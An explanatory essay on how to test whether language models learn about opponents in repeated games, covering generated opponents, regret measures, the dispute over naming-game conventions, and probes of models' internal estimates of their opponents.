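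Xie and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B to play hide-and-seek against ToM2, an opponent that models how another agent learns. They then tested the trained models against two opponents left out of training, a deeper reasoner called ToM3 and GPT-5.4. A good score against the training opponent didn't guarantee a good score against a new one. Against GPT-5.4, the version trained only to choose moves earned +1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider.

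### Generating new opponents

A simple generator gives the opponent a random probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, and another for its first move. Almost nobody will have written about such an opponent, but it may still be a poor test of learning.

Some opponents respond only to the player's last move, cooperating with probability p after a cooperation and q after a defection. Under the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, always cooperating earns an average of 3p a round in a long match, and always defecting earns 1 + 4q. Alternating earns (1 + 4p + 3q)/2, because the opponent is responding to a cooperation whenever the player defects and to a defection whenever the player cooperates. No other strategy earns more than the best of these three. If the experimenter draws p and q uniformly between 0 and 1, alternating is the best reply to 14 percent of the opponents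 and always cooperating to 8 percent. Always defecting is the best reply to 77.5 percent, so a model that defected whatever happened would look like a skilled learner.

The experimenter can avoid this by calculating the best reply to each opponent in advance and keeping a balanced selection. The best reply should also beat the alternatives by enough to show in the scores. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after a cooperation and 0.4 after a defection. Alternating between cooperation and defection earns 2.9 points a round, compared with 2.76 for tit-for-tat, 2.7 for always cooperating and 2.6 for always defecting. Few players would alternate from the start, but the advantage over tit-for-tat is so small that the experimenter would need dozens of 20-round matches to detect it.

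Another method is to use a small automaton, a machine with a few internal states, as the opponent. Each state fixes the opponent's move, and the player's move determines the next state. Two states are too few, because they allow only 26 distinct strategies in a two-action game, including always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Three states allow more than a thousand. Some of these automata cooperate only after an unusual sequence of moves that few players would try, so a low score against them may reflect unlucky exploration.

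Sobotka and colleagues randomly generate both the game and the opponent. They draw each payoff uniformly between 0 and 10, and draw each player's mix of the two actions so that every mix is equally likely. A program plays both sides for up to 30 rounds and the model chooses only the next move, so the model's own earlier play can't have influenced the evidence. But the simulated opponents ignore the other player's moves, so this method can't test whether a model recognises an opponent that responds to it.

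Each generated opponent should play the same model several times. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), a Mixtral model played opponents that defected at random with a set probability. When that probability was below one half, the model's own defection rates fell into two clusters, so a single match could have landed in either one. The paper attributes the large variation against the more cooperative opponents to how the opponent happened to begin.

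### A payoff test and its limits

Suppose a player meets always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat for 20 rounds each, and the prompt states the match length but doesn't identify the opponent. A "prober" defects in round 1. If the opponent also defected, the prober keeps defecting. Otherwise it cooperates in round 2. If the opponent cooperates in round 2 despite the earlier defection, the prober defects for the rest of the match. If the opponent defects, the prober treats it as tit-for-tat, cooperating through round 19 and defecting in round 20.

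| Player | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 100 | 20 | 24 | 48.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 19 | 60 | 46.3 |
| Prober | 98 | 20 | 61 | 59.7 |
| Player told the opponent's rule | 100 | 20 | 62 | 60.7 |

The prober scores within a point of the player that knows every opponent's rule. A model that matched its score would clearly be distinguishing these three opponents, something always-defect and tit-for-tat do not do well. But the prober is a fixed rule that estimates nothing, and a model's training data could have described it or something similar.

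New opponents quickly reveal that the prober doesn't keep updating. Against a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, it defects throughout and earns 20 points when it could have earned 59. Against grim trigger, it sees the defection in round 2, mistakes the opponent for tit-for-tat and cooperates in vain until the last round, earning 6 points. A player that kept updating would also have lost grim trigger's cooperation by defecting in round 1, but after seeing grim trigger defect again in round 3, it could stop cooperating and earn 22. The informed player's 62 is a poor standard here because reaching it requires knowing not to probe.

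### Regret against opponents that respond

Park and colleagues' measure of regret, the shortfall from the score that the best single action, repeated every round, would have earned against the opponent's recorded moves, can rank players in the wrong order when the opponent responds to them. Two tit-for-tat players earn 60 points each over 20 rounds. Defecting every time against the opponent's 20 cooperative moves would have earned 100, so each player has a regret of 40. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns only 24 but has zero regret, because constant defection is also the best single action against the moves it provoked.

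The experimenter should instead calculate how much more another strategy would have earned if the opponent had responded to it. Learning theorists call this difference policy regret. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, always-defect earns 38 points less than the informed player in the table, and tit-for-tat earns two points less.

The best single action is also too easy a standard when the best action keeps changing. In the Stag Hunt with an alternating opponent, a player that matches every move scores half a point a round more than the best single action would. Park and colleagues also describe dynamic regret, which compares each choice with the best choice for that round. This can be too strict, because against an opponent that hunts stag at random 90 percent of the time, even the best player scores 0.3 points a round less than one that knows every move in advance.

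In Park and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 easily followed a sequence in which the better option alternated. When they added noise to the alternation or, in another test, penalised whichever option GPT-4 had just favoured, they could not rule out that its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. These results date from 2024, but the sequences would still make useful opponents.

### When a fixed habit beats an opponent

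Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six models at rock-paper-scissors against two bots with unusual rules. One bot repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats its own last one. The other repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move that its own last one beats. Each bot follows its rule 80 percent of the time and chooses at random after a tie. The table gives each model's rounds won minus rounds lost in a 50-round match, averaged over three matches against each bot.

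| Player | Stay after a win, upgrade after a loss | Downgrade after a win, stay after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.01 | +6.42 |
| Six models, average | +4.50 | −6.44 |
| GPT-4o | +12.33 | −6.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.67 | −5.67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| o1 | +5.33 | −6.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.00 | −20.33 |
| Claude 3.7 | +6.00 | +0.67 |

A player that knew the bot's rule would average about +30 against either, so neither the people nor the models came close.

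The models' wins against the stay-upgrade bot need not reflect any learning. Zheng and colleagues found that many models had a habit of downgrading after a loss, often in more than 60 percent of cases, and that this habit hardly changed between the bots. It helps against the stay-upgrade bot but hurts against the downgrade-stay bot. For example, a model that has just lost with rock to the bot's paper would downgrade to scissors. The stay-upgrade bot will probably play paper again and lose, whereas the downgrade-stay bot will probably switch to rock and win.

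A player that always downgraded after a loss and otherwise chose at random would average about +9 against the stay-upgrade bot and −21 against the downgrade-stay bot. DeepSeek-R1 scored +7.00 and −20.33. Three matches are too few to establish that it was playing this way, but the results look much more like a habit than like learning about the opponent. People did adjust, repeating their winning moves over 20 percentage points more often against the downgrade-stay bot, which is the right reply to a bot that repeats its losing moves.

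Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) struggle to infer an opponent's rule. The results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 support this. But Claude 3.7, which ran with extended thinking, was the only model with a positive margin against both bots, although its +0.67 could easily be due to chance. All six models are now old. Pairing the bots is still a good design, because a habit that beats one will usually lose to the other.

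### Opponents with different depths of reasoning

Sohail and colleagues report stronger evidence of adaptation in GPT-5. They programmed each rock-paper-scissors opponent to reason at one of three depths. A level-0 player does not model its opponent, a level-1 player replies to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player replies to a level-1 opponent. The best reply is to reason one level deeper than the opponent, so a fixed depth can't be the best reply to all three. The models saw the options as the letters J, Q and Z, and each match lasted 40 rounds.

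GPT-5 outscored people and DeepSeek at every opponent level. With each additional level, its average score rose by 0.057 points a round, while people's fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233. It would be hard to score well against all three opponents with a short reactive rule, so learning about the opponent is a more plausible explanation here than in most tournaments, though a more elaborate fixed rule is still possible.

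The comparison with DeepSeek doesn't isolate learning, because GPT-5 reasoned before answering while the standard prompt asked DeepSeek only for a choice. Sohail and colleagues also used a mathematical model to infer, from the players' choices, what depth each player attributed to its opponent. Players whose inferred beliefs were more often right did not score reliably higher. People met all three opponents in turn, but each run of a language model met only one, and the researchers later joined separate runs into artificial three-opponent participants. The experiment therefore can't show how GPT-5 responds when its opponent changes.

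The study's other game shows that a player can score higher against an adaptive opponent without understanding it better. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked their choices and anticipated their reactions. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 percent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 percent, so both almost always shirked. They earned 0.36 and 0.37 a round. People earned 0.55 and GPT-5 earned 0.53.

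When Sohail and colleagues asked the models to predict the employer's choice before each move, DeepSeek's payoff rose to 0.50 and GPT-4.1's to 0.56. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, but DeepSeek's were not. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff also rose, even though its predictions were significantly worse than chance. The employer program exploits predictable players, so a model can earn more simply by varying its choices. An experimenter could test whether this explains the gains by adding a player that varies its moves at random at the same rate.

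### Agents built to model opponents

Some researchers run the model inside a program that explicitly tracks the opponent. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, call theirs Reflective Hypothetical Mind. GPT-4o proposes rules that the opponent might be following and predicts the next move under each. After the opponent moves, the program updates the value V of each hypothesis to V + 0.3(r − V), where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The program accepts a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore needs four correct predictions in a row, which is a substantial part of a ten-round match. One wrong prediction then lowers a value of nearly 1 to about 0.4, so the program stops accepting the hypothesis whether the opponent has changed its rule or only made a mistake.

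This is opponent updating by design, but the Prisoner's Dilemma tests don't show that it handles unfamiliar opponents. Liu and colleagues do not report holding any opponents out. Their set includes grim trigger, always-defect, two prompted language models and a tit-for-tat player that always defects in round 10, which was the last round, so no agent could respond to the change. The most unusual opponent, "Surrender", opens with defection and cooperates permanently once the other player defects in return. Always defecting is the best reply to it, so results against it can't distinguish a learner from an agent that always defects. GPT-4o without the added program earned more against grim trigger and both language models.

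The agent also reflects on its regret after each round, which Liu and colleagues credit with helping it escape mutual defection against tit-for-tat. But their definition of regret holds the opponent's move fixed, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma defection never produces regret and cooperation always does. If the agent does restore cooperation, something else in its reflections must be responsible.

Liu and colleagues also prove that their procedure settles on a best reply, but they assume that the opponent keeps one strategy and that this strategy is among the agent's hypotheses. A change of rule would violate the first assumption, and a truly new opponent would violate the second.

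### Opponents that switch rules

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* replaced one classical strategy with another in the middle of Prisoner's Dilemma matches and measured how many rounds players took to recover. It reports 3.7 rounds for AI players and 5.4 for the ten human participants.

These figures are hard to rely on. According to the abstract, models rival or surpass human adaptability, but according to the introduction, they adapt more slowly than people. For opponents that never switched, the results still list recovery times of 2.1 rounds for AI players and 3.2 for people. If the payoffs are averages per round, some are impossible under the stated 5, 3, 1, 0 scheme. A player that cooperates in 81.4 percent of rounds can earn at most 3.37 points a round, but the paper gives 4.25.

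"Recovery" also seems to mean a return to the earlier rate of cooperation. When a cooperative opponent began defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20 percent and then slowly rose again. Cooperating again is a mistake against an opponent that now defects no matter what the models do.

Even a sound measure of how fast a player adapts would prove little about whether it is learning, because tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy, responds to a change in the opponent's moves after one round. Players that learn can be much slower. Suppose the opponent in the Stag Hunt example hunts stag for several rounds and then switches to hare for good. The table shows how many times the opponent must hunt hare before each player does the same.

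| Player | After 2 stags | After 5 stags | After 10 stags | After 20 stags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian player with two fixed types | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Copies last move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Bayesian player and fictitious play take longer to react to an opponent's change after a long run of stags because they have more earlier evidence to outweigh. A delay that keeps growing with the length of the earlier run would exclude any rule that uses only the last few rounds. The experimenter would also need a placebo history to check whether long prompts alone make the model slower to react.

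A player that expects its opponent to change can react as quickly as the copier. If it assigns a 10 percent chance to a change of type after each round, a single hare after ten stags makes it hunt hare. If that hare was only a slip and the opponent returns to stag, the copier goes back to stag after seeing one stag, while the updating player needs to see two. Comparing responses to a lasting switch and a one-round slip is therefore more useful than timing the first response.

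The most convincing evidence of learning would be a change in play that suits the opponent's new rule and that copying couldn't produce. For example, the opponent could switch from tit-for-tat to cooperating at random two-thirds of the time. As with replayed moves, a copier would keep to its rule, while an updating player should notice that the opponent no longer responds to its moves and start defecting. If the opponent later returned to tit-for-tat, an updating player might also recognise it faster the second time, because the earlier rounds would still be in the log, whereas a copier would respond at the same speed each time.

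Every switch experiment also needs matches without a switch, because models can change how they play for other reasons. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 percent of choices in each of the first nine rounds and never in round 10, which the prompt had identified as the last. If an experimenter had changed the opponent just before that round, the drop could easily have looked like adaptation to the new opponent.

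The format of the history can also hide a switch. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sequence in which the better of two options alternated for a while and then stayed the same until round 500. GPT-4 did better than two standard learning algorithms when given the full history, but much worse than both when given only the total loss for each option. Totals don't show when the losses occurred, so a model given only totals can't distinguish a recent change from an old one. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that may have a similar weakness. The agent uses a second model to imitate the opponent's average behaviour over time, and tests possible replies against that imitation. It improved over repeated negotiations, but if the opponent changed its strategy after round 20, an equally weighted average would still give the old strategy half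 the weight at round 40.

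## The dispute over naming games: negotiation or recall?

In the naming game, a group has to settle on a shared name without anyone announcing one. A program repeatedly picks two players at random, and each proposes a name from a list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Players remember only their last few meetings, but after enough meetings the whole group may be using the same name. Researchers call this shared name a convention.

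Groups of language models can quickly settle on a shared name, and in 2025 two teams of researchers disagreed about why. The models may negotiate by adjusting to the names their partners use, or they may recall from their training text how people play such games. A later experiment showed that a simpler factor, the order of the names in the prompt, can produce instant agreement.

### The original claim

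Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) formed groups of 24 copies of the same model in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. The players chose from ten letters, remembered five meetings, and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the letters in a new random order each time. It described a 100-round game with a single "Player 2" and never mentioned a group.

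If players choose at random, only one meeting in ten produces a match. Yet groups of all four models tested (three 70-billion-parameter Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reached a convention. All except Llama 2 did so within 15 population rounds. That is about 360 meetings if a round is 24 meetings, as in the same researchers' later work. Groups of 200 players also converged, as did groups choosing from 26 names.

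Some letters became the convention more often than others, although the payoffs favoured none of them. With Claude and Llama 2, this happened even though players with no history showed no detectable preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, because it seems to arise from the interactions between players. They also added committed players, who always used a rival letter, and found that a large enough minority could overturn a convention.

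### The objection and the reply

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may be reproducing what they have read about coordination games. On this view, a model only has to recognise that matching is rewarded and recall the usual advice to stick with a choice that has worked, even if it hasn't memorised the naming game itself. In the terms used for two-player games, the prompt would then be cueing a reactive rule.

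To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked each ten times which theory the game resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but the models were less reliable at predicting convergence. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, since the payoffs would still reveal what kind of game it is. They suggest inventing a game that no model could have read about.

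The critics also object that the simulation's code makes players discard all other names after a match, which would make repetition trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend this rule as a standard part of naming games. But according to the original paper, the language models chose from the full list every time and also saw their failed meetings, so it isn't clear that the rule affected their choices.

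The reply's best argument is that a group would stay divided if every player followed the usual advice and kept the first name that worked, because different pairs succeed with different names. The models also seem unaware that they are in a group. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they faced one player or a population, every answer was one player. A player also can't use knowledge of coordination games to work out which of ten equivalent names to choose.

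This is a good argument against recall of that particular rule, but a model could have learned a more flexible one from its training text, such as matching the names that recent partners used. A committed minority could also overturn a convention among players following that rule. The recognition questions don't show whether a model relied on recall either, because it can recognise a game without using what it has read about it.

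### How the models responded to their partners

The original paper also reports how Llama 3.1 chose between two names, Q and M, after different histories. With no history, it chose M 50.8 percent of the time. The table shows how often, after each history, it chose the name its latest partner had used.

| Remembered meetings | Latest partner used M | Latest partner used Q |
|---|---|---|
| One match | 99.0% | 99.7% |
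| One mismatch | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |

After one meeting, Llama 3.1 almost always copies its partner. But a group of strict copiers could not form a convention. When two of them disagree, each adopts the other's name, so the number of players holding each name never changes. Convergence therefore depends on the times when the model doesn't copy.

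After two mismatches, for example, Llama 3.1 usually adopts its latest partner's name if that name is M but not if it is Q. A player that used its history only to estimate which name was more common would treat M and Q alike. Llama 3.1 therefore responds to its partners, but it also prefers M after certain histories only.

That preference weakens one of the reply's arguments. Some Llama 3.1 groups that had settled on the weaker name switched to the stronger one without any committed players. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite this as evidence against recall, since a player following the usual advice would keep a name that works. But a player learning from its partners would also keep it, because every partner it remembers has used that name. The model's preference for the stronger name explains the switch better.

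### Giving each player a different list

Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, as part of SILICA, a set of experiments that compares language models with people. The game again had 24 players, ten names and a memory of five meetings, but this time every player saw the names in the same order. When the program couldn't read a model's answer, it recorded the first name on the list. The program declared a convention once at least 95 percent of the latest 50 meetings had matched, so it couldn't declare one before the 50th meeting.

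Six models reached a convention at exactly that point. Records of the opening meetings survive for five of them, and in all of the first 20 meetings both players chose the first name listed. With random pairing, about 20 of the 24 players make their first choice in those meetings, with no history to draw on. They can't have negotiated those choices, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were recalling a convention.

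But players who chose the first name on a shared list would also agree at once. To test this, Bin Tareaf gave each player its own random ordering of the names and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. The five models still converged on the same names as before, but needed between 75 and 129 meetings. Gemma-2 needed 250 meetings, up from 130. Qwen2.5-7B converged in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as it had with the shared list.

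The control shows that the shared order produced much of the instant agreement. It also shows that most of these models share a preference for one name, because players who just took the first name on their own lists would have chosen different names. The exception was R1-Distill, the only model in the study trained to reason, which converged as fast as before but on E instead of A. The order therefore seems to have affected which name it settled on.

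Bin Tareaf concludes that the models do negotiate once the shared order is gone. This is plausible, but the longer times don't prove it. Suppose players ignore their history and choose a favourite name often enough that 93 percent of meetings match. They would probably meet the criterion for a convention within 100 meetings, because some run of 50 would contain at most two mismatches. If the players are negotiating, the proportion of matches should rise as they gain experience and stop rising if the experimenter replaces their histories with placebos.

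Comparing language models with the classical naming game, in which simple programs follow a fixed rule, doesn't settle whether the models negotiate either. Bin Tareaf's version of the classical game took a median of 2,076 meetings to converge, far more than any of the language models that converged. But Flint Ashery and colleagues report that their version closely matched their language models, most of which settled within about 360 meetings. The two versions evidently differ, so a language model's speed relative to one of them is weak evidence of whether it negotiates.

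Bin Tareaf's result also doesn't overturn the original finding, because Flint Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order of the names. But it shows how easily an experimenter could mistake an effect of the prompt for recall or negotiation.

### Evidence from other models

SILICA tested only open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so its results may not hold for larger ones. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) provides better evidence of negotiation. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each met only three neighbours. They shuffled the list of ten letters for every choice, and they found no detectable preference for any letter in 2,000 prompts without history. Even so, the typical group was down to three or fewer letters after about 200 meetings, though only a minority of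 groups had reached a single letter. Neither list order nor an initial preference can easily explain this narrowing.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the models' choices with those of two simple learners. One used fictitious play, choosing the name that recent partners had used most often, and the other chose the name with the highest average reward per use. Having ten names makes the two easier to tell apart. After a mismatch, fictitious play favours the partner's name, while the reward learner avoids its own name but has no reason to prefer the partner's to the other eight. With only two names, both would switch to the partner's. Fictitious play fitted the models' choices better at every memory length. However, the prompt had instructed the models to analyse their history and pick the name most likely to succeed. This is close to a description of fictitious play, so the models may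 have got their rule for using those histories from the prompt.

When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2 percent. So the response to a given history isn't unique to Gemini, though neither of the other two models played a whole game.

A model's initial preference doesn't reliably predict which convention a group of that model will reach. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), the original team plus one colleague, extracted the choice probabilities of four models for every possible history of up to five meetings. With two names there are 1,365 such histories, including the empty one. When the options were "her" and "his", the models had nearly the same initial tendencies,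 but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his".

The simulated players in that study choose by looking up these probabilities, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the same tables for much larger groups. A fixed table is evidently enough to form a convention, but we can't tell from the table whether its rule came from text about coordination games or from a more general ability to learn from examples.

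### From groups to two-player matches

A naming game mostly tests whether a model can learn what is common in a group. With 24 players, a player's next partner has only about a 20 percent chance of being among the last five it met. So a model that learns which name is popular has not shown that it can learn about a particular opponent.

The outcome can also depend on the number of players. Flint and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay" when it had no history, but that groups of six or more tended towards "gay". With "short" and "tall", by contrast, even pairs always converged on the same word.

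A two-player version could use a scripted partner that chooses one of two names in 80 percent of rounds, regardless of what the model does. Once it had some history, a copier would match this partner in 68 percent of rounds, while a player that had learned the partner's usual name would match it in 80 percent. A model that already preferred that name could reach 80 percent without learning anything, so the experimenter would have to shuffle the list in every prompt and repeat the game with the names exchanged.

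## Measuring what the model believes about its opponent

The designs described so far use a model's choices to infer what it has learned about its opponent. But a model may estimate its opponent's behaviour accurately and still choose badly. GPT-4, for example, could predict the moves of an alternating player but kept choosing its own favourite option. A model may also choose well without any estimate, because the right action is dominant or is the model's default. Some researchers therefore try to measure the estimate itself.

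### Three measures and their controls

The simplest method is to ask the model what its opponent will do next, or how likely each type of opponent is. An experimenter can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the opponent from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes the prompt. Another method is to delete or change the model's estimate of its opponent, in its written reasoning or its activations, and see whether the model acts differently.

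Each method can mislead, but there are controls.

| Method | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a prediction | The question prompts an inference that the model would not otherwise make | Ask in a separate call, and look for the same estimate in activations from a prompt without the question |
| Train a probe | The probe works out the answer itself from the recorded moves | Train the same kind of classifier directly on those moves |
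| Train a probe | The model doesn't use the information that the probe finds | Change the activations, and compare the effect with that of an equally large random change |
| Read the written reasoning | The reasoning doesn't affect the action | Edit the statement about the opponent, let the model continue from there, and compare with an edit to an unrelated sentence |

Asking in a separate call matters because the question can change how a model plays, as it did in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game.

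### Stated beliefs in small card games

After each action the model chose in their five games, Kingston and colleagues asked it in a separate call for the probability of each thing the opponent might be hiding, such as a card. That call did not include the action. They compared the answer with the equilibrium posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays the near-equilibrium strategy. They measured the difference as total variation distance, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

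The table shows the range across the three models when they have no memory of earlier hands. The player that never updates keeps the probabilities it had at its first decision in the hand.

| Source of the belief | Distance, all decisions | Distance, later decisions in a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 0.250–0.288 | 0.420–0.428 |
| Player that never updates | 0.167–0.180 | 0.417–0.491 |
| Equal probability for every possibility | 0.342–0.353 | 0.450–0.511 |

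Over all decisions, the player that never updates is more accurate than all three models, but this comparison favors it because it starts each hand with the exact equilibrium posterior and so has no error at its first decision. On the later decisions, which are a fairer test, Qwen's answers were closer to the posterior than the fixed belief was (0.420 against 0.491), while OLMo's and Mistral's were very slightly farther from it. The opponent's later actions evidently did little to improve the models' answers.

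The target is also wrong for some opponents. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. Suppose the model holds the queen and checks, and the opponent bets. At equilibrium, the opponent would bet with every king and a third of its jacks, so the posterior probability of a king is 75 percent. But an opponent that always bets is equally likely to hold either card, so the correct probability is 50 percent. A model that had worked out how this opponent plays would score a distance of 0.25, while one that hadn't could score a perfect 0. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior is exact only for the near-equilibrium opponent.

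These beliefs are about the hidden state of the current hand, not the opponent's type, so even accurate answers would not show that a model had learned how its opponent plays across hands.

Kingston and colleagues also checked whether each action was a best reply to the model's stated belief. A random action often passes this test, so they calculated a chance level. Qwen put 52.8 percent of its probability on best replies, compared with 37.6 percent by chance. The corresponding figures were 43.1 and 37.5 percent for Mistral, and 39.0 and 36.1 percent for OLMo.

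Relative to chance, Qwen's actions matched best replies to the equilibrium posterior about as well as they matched best replies to its stated beliefs, so the agreement doesn't show that those beliefs guided its actions. The disagreements are also hard to interpret, because the belief prompt described an opponent that could not be exploited, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent. A model could therefore answer both sensibly and still look inconsistent. Using the same description in both prompts would remove this problem.

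### Reading an estimate from activations

Sobotka and colleagues compared the answers of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with the models' activations in three kinds of game. The games were a repeated two-action game with random payoffs, a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which all players except one know a secret word and try to identify the one who doesn't.

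For each task, they trained a linear probe, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of activations. The probe used the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose an action, so no question about the opponent could have prompted the estimate. For the repeated games, they generated 4,000 matches and kept a fifth for the final test.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of the five tasks, including estimating the opponent's strategy and identifying an opponent's card. The exception was the secret-word task, for which Sobotka and colleagues used a cruder method without a trained probe. They conclude that the models represent more about the game than their answers show.

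That may be true, but the probe has an advantage, because it learns from thousands of matches what opponents in this experiment are like. Suppose an opponent has played action A in both rounds so far. The observed frequency of A is 100 percent, but if every mix of actions was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is 75 percent. A probe can learn to make this adjustment. The model's prompt doesn't include how the experimenters chose the opponents, so an answer near 100 percent from the model isn't necessarily a poor inference.

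A probe might also do the counting itself, instead of the model. Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the information in the prompt instead of the activations. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, but was near chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was. The probe's results on type are therefore better evidence that the model had computed something.

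They tested type identification in three conditions. The last column of the table shows how often a player using Bayes' rule would identify the type correctly after 15 rounds. It is calculated from the example types in their prompts, assuming in the second condition that seven of the rounds are red.

| What distinguishes the two types | Probe's accuracy | Bayes' rule, printed example |
|---|---|---|
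| Probability of playing A | above 75% for the larger models | 92% |
| Separate probabilities for red and blue rounds | below 65% | over 99% |
| Payoffs, from which the model must derive each type's equilibrium strategy | sometimes near 50% | 78% |

The drop from the first condition to the second probably reflects a real difficulty in combining the evidence, since the evidence in the printed example is stronger. A small neural-network probe showed the same drop, so the restriction to linear probes doesn't explain it. The third condition is less clear because even an ideal player would often confuse its two example types, which play A with probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.70.

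Sobotka and colleagues also used the probes to check how the estimate changed from round to round. Under Bayes' rule, a given move changes the odds between two fixed types by the same factor in any round, as choosing stag does in the Stag Hunt example. Early in the match, the changes in the probes' estimates were roughly the right size. By round 10, the correlation between these changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value, and in later rounds the changes were too small.

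A player that expected its opponent to switch types could show a similar pattern, because one more stag choice after a long run of them would barely change its estimate. However, the prompt gave each type one fixed strategy, so the model had little reason to expect a switch.

In round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. The middle moves may also have less influence on the model's choice, but this result doesn't establish that, because a move can be recoverable from the activations without affecting the choice. Changing each past move in the log, one at a time, would directly test how much it influences the choice.

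### From the estimate to the action

Sobotka and colleagues next asked how much the models would have earned by playing the best reply to the probe's estimate. In about 95 percent of 1,000 repeated games, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play. They call the difference a belief-action gap.

The 95 percent figure makes the gap look larger than it is. They compared the best reply with the model's full set of action probabilities, so a model that chose the better action 99 percent of the time would still have fallen slightly short. The conclusion held when they scored only the model's most likely action, but the size of the models' losses is more informative than their frequency.

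The table shows how much of the gap between random choice and the best possible play each player closes. The second row is calculated for randomly generated games and opponents like theirs, and the third follows from their figures for Llama.

| Player | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% |
| Ignores the history and assumes the opponent plays both actions equally often | 86.5% |
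| Plays the best reply to the probe's estimate | 97.5% |
| Knows the opponent's strategy | 100% |

A player that never looked at the opponent's moves would have done far better than Llama. Llama could have made about four-fifths of the available improvement by comparing the payoffs better, without any information about the opponent, partly because half of such games have a dominant action. Most of the gap therefore isn't a failure to act on an estimate of the opponent. Testing only games in which the best reply depends on the opponent would measure that failure much better.

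Part of Llama's difficulty was a bias toward the letter A. The model often gave A a probability above 90 percent when A was the best reply to the probe's estimate, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. Swapping the order of the options did not remove the bias. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced it and changed the models' actions considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. The belief-action gap was smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

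The opposite result, a good action without an accurate estimate, seems to appear when the two types differ only in their payoffs. Llama chose the best reply in 94 percent of these games and Qwen3 in 86 percent, although the probes had the most trouble identifying the type in them. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the moves and payoffs. But in the printed example, both of the model's actions are equally good on average against an opponent playing its equilibrium strategy, so neither would be a mistake. If many of the games were like this, that could explain the high scores more simply, and the scores would be weak evidence of how the models chose.

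They also tested whether the estimate influences the action by adding the probe's weights to the activations. This steering pushes the estimate towards a different opponent strategy. They checked whether the action probabilities moved closer to those the model gave when the opponent had that strategy. In the repeated games, this happened in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed close to 50 percent, and steering had no clear effect in The Chameleon.

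The 70 percent result suggests that the estimate has some influence, but 50 percent may be too low a baseline. If a model strongly prefers A, almost any disturbance could make its choices more even, which might often bring them closer to the target. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show how often this happens. Weak steering doesn't prove that the model ignores its estimate, because, as Sobotka and colleagues point out, the probe may capture only part of what the model uses when it chooses.

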